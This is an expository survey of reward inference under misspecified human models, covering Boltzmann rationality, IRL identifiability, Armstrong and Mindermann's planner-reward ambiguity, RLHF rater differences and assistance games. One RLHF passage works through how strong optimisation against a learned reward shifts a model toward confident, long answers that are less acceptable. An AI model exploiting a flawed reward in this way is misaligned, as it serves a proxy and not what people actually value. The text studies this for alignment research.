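People depart from the Boltzmann formula in many ways that no β can capture. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether a slightly wrong model of the person can lead to a badly wrong reward function. They measured the model's error by its *KL divergence* from the person's behaviour, the average of ln(true probability / assumed probability) over the person's actions. They measured the reward function's error by the squared distance between its inferred and true parameters, which are the numbers that define it.

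The first result is that a person can behave almost exactly as the assumed model predicts in every situation, yet their observed actions can lead the assistant to a reward function whose squared distance from the true one is more than half the largest possible. It is possible to construct such a person for any problem with a continuous range of actions, any assumed model and any set of observed actions.

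In an example from Hong and colleagues, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and wants a low one. The person's one quirk is that they wildly overvalue a tiny range of numbers next to 1. The range is so narrow that the quirk barely affects their behaviour overall. But if the assistant's only observation falls inside it, the assistant concludes that the person wants high numbers. The example depends on the quirk being exactly where the data happen to be, which Hong and colleagues think is unlikely in practice.

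Their second result gives conditions under which the error stays under control:

average squared reward error ≤ (2 / c) × average model error

One condition is that a single reward function fits the data best. The other, *strong log-concavity*, requires the logarithm of an action's probability to curve downwards at a rate of at least c as the reward parameters change, both in the person's real behaviour and in the assistant's model of it. Roughly, if raising a reward makes an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. Hong and colleagues show that even simple problems can break this rule. In a 3 × 3 grid, moving up is the best choice when a certain reward is below 4 or above 6, but not when it is in between.

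The guarantee is also weaker than it looks. Because it limits the squared distance, halving the model error reduces the guaranteed distance by only about 30%. For short-sighted people, Hong and colleagues give a limit on the model error that depends on the gap between the assumed and true discount factors. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, an assumed discount factor of 0.98 and a true one of 0.97, that limit is a divergence of 167. By comparison, the divergence between a traveller who buys fast tickets 73% of the time and one who buys them 27% of the time is only 0.46.

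Their experiments were more encouraging than these numbers. They simulated people who were short-sighted, who overestimated their control over events, or who were still learning the task. In each case, small errors in the model led to small errors in the inferred reward function. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. An assistant that assumed near-perfect play misjudged where they were trying to land. As the researchers gradually changed its model to match how people really played, the error shrank smoothly. However, the assistant had to infer only one number in each test, either the value of a goal or the position of the landing pad, so there were few ways for it to go wrong.

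### Which models tolerate which errors

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for guarantees that hold for any reward function. They assume unlimited data, and call a model *robust* to an error if the assistant is certain to infer a reward function equivalent to the true one despite the error. Two reward functions are equivalent by their weaker standard if they have the same best policies, and by their stronger standard if they rank all policies in the same order, which matters if the best policy is unavailable.

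They compared three models of the person: perfect choice, the Boltzmann model, and *maximum causal entropy*, in which the person maximises their reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably.

| Assumed model | Errors it tolerates under the weaker standard | Errors it tolerates under the stronger standard |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect choice | None | None, and it can't recover the full ranking even when it is correct |
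| Boltzmann | Any behaviour in which every action is possible and the best actions are the most likely | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Fewer than the Boltzmann model | A wrong weight on the bonus |

The weaker standard covers a traveller who buys the wrong ticket 10% of the time whatever the stakes, because they are still more likely to buy the right one. It doesn't cover a traveller who usually buys the wrong ticket because they underestimate how tedious the slow train will be.

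None of the three models is robust to an error in the discount factor γ or in the assistant's assumptions about the consequences of the person's actions. That result left open whether a small error in γ causes only a small error in the inferred reward function. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that, however small the error in γ, the inferred reward function can be at a distance of about 0.5 from the true one. This distance is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 when they rank them in the opposite order.

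This happens because some parts of a reward function cancel out at one discount factor but not at another. Suppose a reward function gives the traveller 990 for entering a station and takes away 1,000 one step later. At γ = 0.99, the later loss is discounted to 990, so the two amounts cancel and an assistant that assumes this γ can't tell from the traveller's behaviour whether they exist. At γ = 0.98, the loss is discounted to 980, so going through the station is worth an extra 10. Larger amounts leave a larger remainder, so even a very small error in γ can be unsafe.

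People may not have a constant discount factor. Many behavioural studies suggest that they discount *hyperbolically*, giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1 / (1 + kt). *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates this with a gym membership, using k = 1. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and the benefit afterwards 30. Before joining, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person joins. Once they have joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home. The paper proves that an assistant generally can't identify the best policy from the behaviour of people who discount like this, even if it knows how they discount and can watch them forever.

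### Why these results seem to conflict

Hong and colleagues found that small errors in γ have limited effects, while Skalse and Abate found that even a tiny error can have large effects. Both results hold because they rest on different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that one reward function fits best, which rules out hidden amounts like those at the station. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems violate this assumption, and that nobody has shown when strong log-concavity should hold. But their own result allows every possible reward function, including ones that no sensible person has, and they accept that a narrower set might avoid the problem. An assistant that only has to learn how its user weighs price against speed is closer to the situation Hong and colleagues describe, and is less exposed to the worst case than one that could learn almost any reward function.

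The two groups also measure error differently. Suppose the fast train is better by 0.01, but the assistant infers that the cheap one is better by 0.01. Skalse and Abate's distance is 1, the maximum, because the order is reversed, while the squared distance is only 0.0004. The traveller loses 0.01 per journey. Now suppose the fast train is better by 1 and the assistant infers 10. The squared distance is 81, but Skalse and Abate's distance is 0 because the order is right. The traveller loses nothing as long as the assistant only has to choose a train.

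*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) avoids this problem by measuring how much an error worsens the result in the task at hand. The method finds every reward function that fits the evidence, then chooses the action whose worst possible loss across all of them is smallest. This protects the person only if the true reward function is in that set, and a wrong model of the person can exclude it. One way to make that less likely is to assume only a limit on how far the person's behaviour falls short of the best, and no particular pattern of mistakes.

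Results on β conflict in a similar way. Skalse and Abate prove that with unlimited data a wrong β does no harm, because it changes only how strong the traveller's preference seems, and the assistant still buys the right ticket. Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β can do a lot of harm, but they gave their assistant only five pieces of feedback, so a few mistakes could mislead it. Their candidate reward functions were also all the same overall size, so the assistant couldn't correct for a wrong β by shrinking the rewards. Even with unlimited data, misjudging the strength of the preference would matter if the assistant had to weigh the traveller's gain from a better ticket against the bother of answering a question.

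### Options the person never considered

An assistant can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing between. The Boltzmann formula compares the chosen option with all the others, so an assistant with the wrong list of options can infer the wrong preferences even with the right β.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shop that sells an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging and a cheaper, dull-looking pack that contains more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packs will infer that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. If the shopper overlooks the cheaper pack every week, the robot will become more certain of this. The Boltzmann model isn't robust to this error even by Skalse and Abate's weaker standard,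 because the shopper's most likely choice is not the best one.

Freedman and colleagues tested this with simulated people who always demonstrated the best route they knew of, so the only error was in the robot's list of options. They defined five kinds of mismatch between the robot's list and the person's, and ran 24 cases of each. They measured regret, the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that had the right list. The median regret was zero for every kind of mismatch, so a wrong list often made no difference to what the robot did.

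The averages varied much more. When the best route was on both lists, average regret was within 0.04 of zero. When the robot's list contained all of the person's routes plus a better one the person had missed, it was 0.23. It rose to 2.06 when the person had missed the best route and also knew routes that weren't on the robot's list. A few cases with very high regret, up to 24.7, account for most of that average. In such cases, the best route the person knew could be the worst on the robot's list, and the robot then learned the opposite of what the person wanted.

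Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list of options, since the worst results occurred when its list lacked options that the person had. That would not have helped with the peanuts, because the robot's list already included both packs. The robot would have needed to ask whether the shopper had seen the cheaper one, and Freedman and colleagues also propose that robots check their lists with people. If the person does something that isn't on the robot's list, that clearly shows the robot's model is wrong, and the robot can fall back on a safe default.

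### Many raters, one β

In RLHF, the usual formula gives every rater β = 1. This would be harmless if all the raters were equally careful, because it would only change the scale of the learned rewards.

When raters differ in reliability, an algorithm that assumes they are all the same can misjudge the relative sizes of gaps in quality. Suppose half the raters are careful (β = 3), half are careless (β = 0.2), and all of them compare the same pairs of answers. When one answer is better by 1, it gets 75% of the votes, which an algorithm that assumes β = 1 interprets as a gap of 1.1. When it is better by 3, it gets 82% of the votes, which the algorithm interprets as a gap of 1.5. The second gap is three times as large as the first, but the algorithm estimates it as only about 40% larger. The careful raters almost always choose the better answer in both cases, so their votes reveal little about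 which gap is larger, and the careless raters add mostly noise.

The error is worse if the two groups judge different things. Suppose the careful raters compare writing style, and the careless ones compare medical advice that they can't assess well. If the better answer is better by 1 unit in both cases, the algorithm infers a gap of 3 for style and 0.2 for medical advice, so it would treat the difference in style as fifteen times as important.

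Training a model on the learned reward function can make such errors more costly. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the learned reward r into two parts:

r = α × q + (1 − α) × s

Here q is how acceptable an answer really is, s is an irrelevant feature that the preference data happen to reward, and α is the weight on q. Training multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r / λ) and rescales. A smaller λ lets the model move further from its original behaviour.

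Suppose two answers are equally likely before training, and let α = 0.6. Answer A has q = 0.9 and s = 0.2, so its learned reward is 0.62. Answer B is less acceptable (q = 0.6) but long and confident (s = 1), so its learned reward is 0.76. With λ = 0.1, training raises the probability of B from 50% to 80%, and average acceptability falls from 0.75 to 0.66. With λ = 0.02, which makes the optimisation stronger, the probability of B rises to 99.9% and average acceptability falls to 0.60. The average learned reward increases with each of these changes.

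*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats this as decision-making with a misspecified model. It notes that a reward function can predict the raters' existing choices well and still be unreliable for the unusual answers that training steers the model towards, such as repetitive or very long ones. One remedy it discusses is to penalise answers whose reward estimates are less trustworthy. This should help where there are few comparisons, but it would not fix the medical example. With enough votes from the careless raters, the algorithm can estimate the gap of 0.2 very precisely, and its statistics would not show that the gap should be as large as the one for style.

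## Can a person's goals be separated from their mistakes?

The votes on medical advice have another possible explanation. Careless raters (β = 0.2) comparing answers with a gap of 1 would split their votes exactly as more careful raters (β = 1) would over a gap of 0.2, so an assistant couldn't tell the two cases apart by collecting more of these votes. It has this problem whenever it doesn't know how a person's goals lead to their choices. If it does know, it may still be unsure of the goals, but it can learn more about them by watching the person in different situations.

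### What a change of timetable reveals

Suppose the fast train ends at a station with a good café, and the traveller makes Boltzmann errors with a known β of 1. They buy the fast ticket 95% of the time, so the fast journey is better by 3. The assistant can't tell how much of that comes from speed and how much from the café, because every fast ticket includes both. Then the timetable changes, and the slow train goes to the café instead. The traveller now buys the fast ticket 73% of the time, so the fast journey is now better by only 1. Since speed plus café is worth 3 and speed minus café is worth 1, speed is worth 2 and the café is worth 1.

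Before the change, no number of tickets could have settled this. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general rule that no amount of behaviour in one environment can answer such questions. Skalse and colleagues proved that, when the person makes Boltzmann errors with a known β, exactly two kinds of change to the reward leave behaviour the same. Reward can move between a step and the situation it leads to, as between the train ride and the café, or among an action's possible outcomes if their average reward stays the same.

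Two environments can be enough to remove this ambiguity if they differ in the right ways. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the assistant choose where the person gives the next demonstration. In one test, a simulated person walked through mazes of 49 squares, three of which were goals of unknown value, and the assistant could choose from 100 mazes. When it always chose the maze it expected to learn the most from, it did as well after 20 demonstrations as an assistant that went through the mazes in turn did after 100. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The simulated person wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that all the ordinary squares were worth the same.

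They also tested the learned reward functions in 1,000 new environments. The worst loss ranged from about one-sixth to one-half of the loss from learning in a single environment, depending on how varied the training environments were. Some error can remain, however many demonstrations the person gives, if a new environment depends on a part of the reward function that none of the available training environments reveals. The main guarantees also assume that the assistant knows β and that the person's errors follow the model.

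### When the mistakes are unknown too

Now suppose the traveller doesn't enjoy the café, but a photograph of it on the booking page makes whichever train goes there look better by 1. Under both timetables, they would buy the same tickets as a traveller who does enjoy it. An assistant should count the café as worth 1 if the traveller enjoys it and ignore it if the photograph misleads them. Removing the photograph might not show which is true, because a traveller who enjoys the café may need the photograph to know which train goes there.

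Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this problem is general. They split a person's policy π into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward function into behaviour:

p(R) = π

The planner contains all the person's good judgement, habits and biases. The Boltzmann formula with a particular β is one possible planner. Armstrong and Mindermann then assume that the assistant already knows π completely, including what the person would do in situations that have never come up, so further observation can't add anything.

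The first theorem in "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) is that for every policy π and reward function R, there is a planner p for which p(R) = π. The proof uses the planner that ignores R and always produces π. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

They combine this with an earlier result about corrupted reward signals to show how badly an assistant could do. Suppose it has to buy one of two tickets, each with a reward between −1 and 1. The most it can lose by choosing the wrong one is 2. Without any assumption about the planner, either ticket could be the wrong one by that much, so the best it can do is toss a coin, which limits the expected loss to 1. In general, whatever the assistant does, its loss under some reward function is at least half of the largest possible loss. Lazzati and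 Metelli's worst-case method can't improve on this, but it measures the remaining loss, which the assistant can use to recognise that it needs more information.

The theorem is correct, but it treats every imaginable planner as a serious possibility. Few people would believe that a traveller's purchases have nothing to do with what the traveller wants. Scientists also face endless explanations that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simple ones, so an assistant might do the same.

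### Why simplicity may not help

Consider a traveller who always buys the fast ticket, except when the website has preselected the cheap one. Each of these explanations predicts all of their purchases:

| Explanation | What the traveller wants | How they choose | What the assistant would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | The fast train | Well, but they accept preselected tickets | Always fast |
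| Fully rational | Whichever ticket they in fact buy | Perfectly | Fast, but cheap if preselected |
| Indifferent | Nothing | By a fixed rule | Either |
| Perfectly anti-rational | To avoid whichever ticket they in fact buy | As badly as possible | Cheap, but fast if cheap is preselected |
| Plausible, reversed | The cheap train | As if they wanted the opposite | Always cheap |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the three in the middle degenerate. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The shortest program for any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour needs only one more instruction, "run the planner on the reward function", to produce the behaviour itself. A few more instructions then produce any of the degenerate explanations, for instance by giving a reward of 1 to whatever the person does. The degenerate explanations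 are therefore almost as simple as the simplest explanation of any kind.

This proof depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which a single symbol stands for the true explanation, so the result applies only to languages in which the basic steps are short, which seems a reasonable condition. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a proof that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't change the conclusion much.

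The argument also depends on a conjecture that the true explanation is much longer than the degenerate ones. The true explanation has to specify how large each mistake is in each situation. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and thousands of years of thinking about rationality have not produced a simple rule for it.

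These are good reasons to think that the true explanation is complicated, but the behaviour is extremely complicated too. If people act by pursuing goals through a fallible planner, the shortest program for their behaviour might contain those goals and that planner, so the true explanation could be the shortest. Even a small difference in length would matter, because the usual way of favouring simplicity halves an explanation's prior probability for each extra bit, and ten extra bits make it about 1,000 times less probable. But a brain may not contain anything that corresponds to a single reward function.

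The reversed explanation is harder to dismiss because it differs from the plausible one by only two minus signs, and either could be shorter. A program can describe the traveller as seeking speed or as avoiding delay, and the two descriptions may be equally long. If an assistant mistook the table of delays for a table of rewards, it would buy the slowest ticket.

### What the assistant has to assume

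Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the assistant needs *normative assumptions* that it can't derive from observation alone. These are assumptions about what people are likely to want, or about what counts as reasonable behaviour.

In the ticket example, a few assumptions would be enough. If the assistant assumes that travellers usually do better by their own choices than by random ones, it can reject the anti-rational, reversed and indifferent explanations. The indifferent one fails because someone who wants nothing can't do better or worse. If the assistant also assumes that travellers care about journeys and not about which box a website has ticked, it can reject the fully rational explanation.

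Either assumption could be wrong. Some people may be happy to take the preselected ticket because it saves them having to think. The assumptions also have to rule out much more than a short list of absurd cases. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an explanation can treat the person as indifferent in some situations and fully rational in others, so simple rules against either extreme wouldn't exclude it. And the assistant couldn't tell from either assumption whether the traveller likes the café or was misled by the photograph.

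Their poker example shows how easily such assumptions go unnoticed. Alice has a very strong hand, and Bob can beat it only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, so the hand ends and the winner takes the money. She may want the money and trust the odds. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the cards. Her call fits both explanations, even though their reward functions are exact opposites in this hand.

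Watching Alice play a hand in which she knows Bob's cards would reveal her goal only if she acts on it sensibly once she knows the facts. One could also look at how she reaches her decision. If Alice were a computer program, her code might show whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. This works only if the names in the code mean what they seem to mean, and a brain has no such labels.

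### Careful about little, or careless about a lot?

The Boltzmann model has a small version of the same problem. Choices depend only on β times the reward, so multiplying every reward by 5 and dividing β by 5 does not change the behaviour an assistant observes. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) describes the same ambiguity in two-player games, where a highly rational player with little at stake behaves like a highly irrational one with a lot at stake.

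The signs of β and the gap are ambiguous too. A β of −1 and a gap of −1 give the same probabilities as a β of 1 and a gap of 1, but the negative values describe a traveller who prefers the cheap train and tends to choose against that preference. The usual rule that β can't be negative is therefore a normative assumption.

The scale doesn't affect which train to buy, but it matters when the assistant is deciding whether to ask. Suppose it starts from even odds, sees one fast ticket, and knows that β times the gap is 1:

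| β | Gap | Belief in "fast" | Expected loss from acting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.73 | 1.34 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.09 |

If a question makes the traveller worse off by 0.2 and always gets a correct answer, the assistant should ask in the first two cases and act without asking in the third. The traveller's choices between trains would be the same in all three.

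Researchers often remove the ambiguity by fixing the size of the rewards. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), a paper on personalising AI models, makes the weights in the reward function add up to 1. Virk and colleagues fix the size of the weights, and show that if the assumed size is wrong, the estimate of rationality is wrong by the same factor, but the relative weights are still accurate. The relative weights are enough to work out how the traveller values speed against price, but not how either compares with a minute spent answering a question, unless time was one of the things the traveller was choosing between.

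Choices that involve the traveller's time can supply the missing comparison. Suppose the traveller picks the better ticket 73% of the time when both are equally quick to book, but only 62% of the time when the better one takes an extra minute of form-filling. The log-odds are 1.0 and 0.5, so losing a minute is half as bad as taking the wrong train, whatever β is. The expected loss from acting now is 0.27 times the loss from taking the wrong train, so a question with a reliable answer is worth asking if it takes less than about half a minute. This assumes that β is the same in both kinds of choice and that a minute of form-filling is as annoying as a minute of questions.

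### Watching people pursue a known goal

If the assistant knows what someone is trying to do, it can study their mistakes directly. Ghosal and colleagues did this when they used practice tasks to measure β. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn a person's whole planner. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. If we assume that people make only random errors, we can't tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

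Watching the student write many papers would not be enough either. Even if people plan in the same way across similar tasks, someone who pursues one goal perfectly looks the same as someone who pursues the opposite goal as badly as possible. Shah and colleagues therefore assumed either that the assistant knows the reward function for some tasks or that people plan almost optimally. In simulations, learning how a person plans could give better results than making a wrong assumption about them. But the neural network used to learn this planned only approximately, which reduced accuracy more than learning the biases improved it.

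*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) skips the planner and trains a neural network on examples of behaviour whose reward functions are known. The network learns to predict the reward of any situation from the behaviour, without a theory of why people err. In the main experiments, which used simulated robot arms, it learned from 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 situations labelled with their rewards.

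In one test, the task was to pick up an object and place it at a goal, but the demonstrations showed an arm only reaching towards the goal. A robot trained on the inferred rewards closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards. Robots that imitated the demonstrations made no progress. The method also worked well when the demonstrations were consistently wrong, such as when the arm reached for a point offset from the goal. The network can learn to correct for this when it is trained with known rewards. On the earlier benchmark of Shah and colleagues, the method recovered almost all the available reward for every type of simulated bias.

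These results don't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the known rewards supply information that behaviour alone can't. Schwarzer and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited data and a good enough network, their method does as well as the available behaviour allows. But the people and tasks it is used with must come from the same distribution as those in training. A traveller who books carefully in a practice session and hastily at work would violate this condition, and the bookings at work might not reveal it. Someone also has to know the true rewards. The researchers knew them in their simulations, but extending the method to estimated rewards is still an open problem.

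Another option is to assume a limit on how bad people's choices are. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) keep every reward function under which each demonstrator falls short of the best by no more than a stated amount. Additional demonstrators can shrink this set but never enlarge it. They prove that a sufficiently varied group can narrow it down to reward functions that favour the best behaviour, even if nobody comes close to that behaviour. But someone has to state the limits, and a limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward function. A limit also can't rule out the possibility that the person is fully rational. Kim and colleagues need further conditions to exclude uninformative reward functions, such as one that rewards everything equally.

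People manage to interpret each other without any of these methods. The observers who watched a character waste its only key still recognised which gem it wanted. Because their theorem also applies to human observers, Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must share assumptions about one another that go beyond a preference for simplicity. An assistant could try to learn these assumptions from people's judgements about other people's mistakes. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and that people disagree about which choices between gambles are rational and sometimes change their minds. An assistant that learned from one group's judgements might misread members of another.

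### An answer is behaviour too

The theorem still applies if we ask the traveller whether they like the café, because a policy includes what a person says as well as what they buy. Researchers model answers in the same way as other behaviour. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists work that applies the Boltzmann model to stated preferences, reward functions that people write down and ordinary language.

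Asking a question can help distinguish between explanations that predict the same choices. Suppose a traveller buys fast train tickets 27% of the time. They may prefer the cheap, slow train by 1, or they may prefer the fast one by 1 but underestimate the tedium of the slow one by 2. If these explanations start out equally likely, they remain so however many purchases the assistant sees. But the assistant could ask, after a slow journey, whether it was more tedious than the traveller expected. If a traveller with the bias would say yes 90% of the time and one without it 10% of the time, a yes raises the probability of the bias from 0.5 to 0.9.

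The 90% and 10% are assumptions about how people answer. If the assistant thought the two figures were just as likely to be reversed, a yes would leave its belief at 0.5. But it is easier to defend the assumption that people usually answer truthfully about a journey they have just taken than to list every bias that might affect a purchase. If the assistant instead asks before the journey which train the traveller would enjoy more, the traveller will probably underestimate the tedium again, and the assistant may treat one mistake as two independent pieces of evidence.

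## What changes when the person knows the assistant is learning?

Hadfield-Menell gave Filan the example that some people avoid clicking on things they would like to see, because they know the website will then show them more of the same. An assistant that assumed these people click on whatever they want to see would misjudge their preferences, because they choose partly to influence what the website learns.

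Most of the models so far assume *literal* behaviour, in which the person acts as they would alone. Someone who knows that an assistant is learning from them may be *pedagogic*, choosing actions partly to teach it, even if those actions are slightly worse for them in the short term.

### A game in which only one player knows the goal

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe this as an assistance game between a person and an assistant. It has eight parts:

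| Part | What it is | In the ticket example |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible situations | The timetable and the tickets bought so far |
| A_H | The person's actions | Buy fast, buy cheap or do nothing |
| A_R | The assistant's actions | The same three |
| T | The chance of each next situation, given both players' actions | Whether the traveller makes a connection |
| Θ | The possible goals, of which only the person sees the true one, θ | Fast or cheap |
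| R | The shared reward, which depends on the situation, both actions and θ | 1 for a journey on the preferred train |
| P₀ | The starting probabilities of situations and goals, which both players know | One half for each goal |
| γ | The discount factor | How much later journeys count |

At each step, both players see the current situation, choose their actions and see what the other did. A solution is a pair of policies that together earn as much reward as possible on average. The off-switch game is a small example. In later versions of the general game, called partially observable assistance games, the players can see different parts of the situation.

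The shared reward gives the person a reason to teach and the assistant a reason to learn, even though the game contains no bonus for either. The assistant can't earn much of that reward without knowing θ, and it will earn more when it is better informed. Both the person and the assistant will give up some reward now if the information will bring more later.

Games where several players have private information are usually extremely hard to solve, because each player has to reason about everything the others may have seen. Here only θ is private, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a coordinator that sees what both players see, but not θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the assistant an action and the person a rule, such as "buy a fast ticket if you want the fast train, and otherwise do nothing". It then updates its belief about θ from what the person does.

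The coordinator's problem is a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), which has one decision-maker and a hidden state. Each hidden state combines a situation and a goal θ, so there are |S| × |Θ| of them. Some best pair of policies therefore depends only on the current situation and the assistant's belief about θ, and the assistant can forget how it arrived at that belief. But this solution assumes that the players agree on their policies before the game starts, which people and their assistants seldom do.

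### Paperclips and staples

In an example from the same paper, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot starts out believing that θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Someone working alone would make two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above 0.5. If θ were exactly 0.5, making one of each would be as good as either of those options.

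Suppose the robot expects this literal behaviour. If it sees two staples, it concludes that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that it should then act as if θ equalled that average, so it makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

| The person makes | Their own items are worth | The robot then makes | Total reward |
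|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 2(1 − θ) | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
| One of each | 1 | 50 of each | 51 |
| Two paperclips | 2θ | 90 paperclips | 92θ |

A person who knows how the robot will respond should compare the totals. Making one of each is better than making two staples when 51 > 92(1 − θ), which means θ > 41/92, and better than making two paperclips when 51 > 92θ, which means θ < 51/92. The person should therefore make one of each when θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554.

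At θ = 0.49, making one of each instead of two staples loses the person 0.02, but it raises the value of the robot's output from 45.9 to 50. At θ = 0.445, making one of each would lose the person 0.11, and getting the robot to make 50 of each would add only 0.05. The person should therefore make two staples and accept slightly worse output from the robot.

If the robot realises that the person is teaching, it has no reason to change its responses. Making one of each item now means that θ is in the middle range, where its average is still 0.5. In this game, teaching raises the average total only slightly, from 69 to about 69.3, because 89% of people would make the same items anyway.

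Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task. A demonstrator steered a robot around a grid for half of the available time, and then the robot started from a random square and acted alone. The rewards were spread around either 3 or 10 points on the grid. An expert demonstrator goes straight to the best area and stays there, so the robot learns where that area is and little else. An instructive demonstrator picks the path with the highest value of

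reward along the path − η × (mismatch)²

The mismatch is the difference between what the path visits and what the robot would expect someone with this goal to visit. The parameter η sets how much teaching matters. In one example, the instructive path visited both high-reward areas, and the robot's estimate of the grid's rewards was much more accurate.

Across 500 random reward functions, the robot's regret was lower after instructive demonstrations than after expert ones (p < 0.0001). The robot still assumed that it was watching an expert, so teaching helped even though the robot didn't account for it. Teaching helped most when the robot assumed an intermediate level of rationality. A robot that assumes random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, and one that assumes perfect behaviour can't distinguish between goals that share a best path. Algorithms generated the demonstrations,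 so the experiment doesn't show whether people teach this way.

### Reading actions as messages

A *pragmatic* assistant interprets the person's actions as chosen partly to teach it. This is circular because the best way to teach depends on how the assistant will interpret each action, and the best interpretation depends on how the person teaches. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) look for a way of teaching and a way of interpreting that are consistent with each other. They assume the person follows the Boltzmann model, but they include an action's effect on the assistant's belief in its value.

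In their example, a person wants to make soup, but the robot helping them guesses salad. The person waits for a turn instead of adding spinach. A literal robot learns too little from this to change its guess. From the same behaviour, a pragmatic robot infers that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach to make that clear, so it switches to soup.

They also calculated how often the pair would cook the right dish when there were four recipes:

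| | β = 1 | β = 2.5 | β = 5 | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal person and literal robot | 24% | 38% | 46% | 71% |
| Pedagogic person and pragmatic robot | 29% | 70% | 97% | 100% |

The person's behaviour and the robot's interpretation both differ between the rows, so the table can't show how much each of them contributes.

There may also be several matching ways for the person to teach and the assistant to interpret. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a person who has a red button and a blue button for requesting red and blue objects. The person and the assistant could agree that each button means the other colour, and this would work just as well.

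The office-supplies game also has a reversed code, in which the person makes two staples to request 90 paperclips. They would lose at most 2 units out of 92 by doing this. But if the robot doesn't know about the reversal, someone who values only paperclips makes two staples, receives 90 more staples and ends up with nothing they value. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that an arbitrary code can carry any amount of information about a goal, but there is no limit to the harm if the two sides use different codes. Plain demonstrations carry less information, but they rely only on people roughly doing what they want.

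### Leaving the person's choices to the person

The coordinator's problem grows very quickly with the number of goals, because a rule for the person has to specify an action for every goal. With four recipes and four possible actions, there are 4⁴ = 256 rules. The coordinator has to combine each rule with each of the assistant's four actions, which gives 1,024 options at every step.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid searching through the rules. A plan for the assistant states what it will do now and how it will respond to each of the person's possible actions. The person knows the goal, so once the plan is fixed, simple arithmetic gives the value Q of each of their actions. The algorithm can assume that the person takes the best one:

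V(s, θ) = R(s, θ) + γ × max over a_H of Q(s, θ, a_H)

Here V is the value of the plan, and Q(s, θ, a_H) is the expected value of the part of the plan that follows the person's action a_H. The algorithm still finds an optimal solution, but it now only has to search over the assistant's actions, so it considers 4 options per step instead of 1,024. In general, this divides the work at each step by the number of the person's actions raised to the power of the number of goals.

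The standard method took 395 seconds to solve a game with two ingredients and three recipes, while the new method took 0.11 seconds. The standard method ran out of memory with four recipes, but the new one solved a game with six in 0.31 seconds.

The same change makes room for people who make mistakes. Instead of taking the maximum, the algorithm can average over the person's actions:

V(s, θ) = R(s, θ) + γ × sum over a_H of [ P(a_H | Q) × Q(s, θ, a_H) ]

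P(a_H | Q) can be the Boltzmann formula or any other rule in which the person's choice depends on the values Q. The person's mistakes can take many forms, but the assistant has to know the rule. The values depend on the assistant's later responses, so the person still teaches the assistant, though imperfectly.

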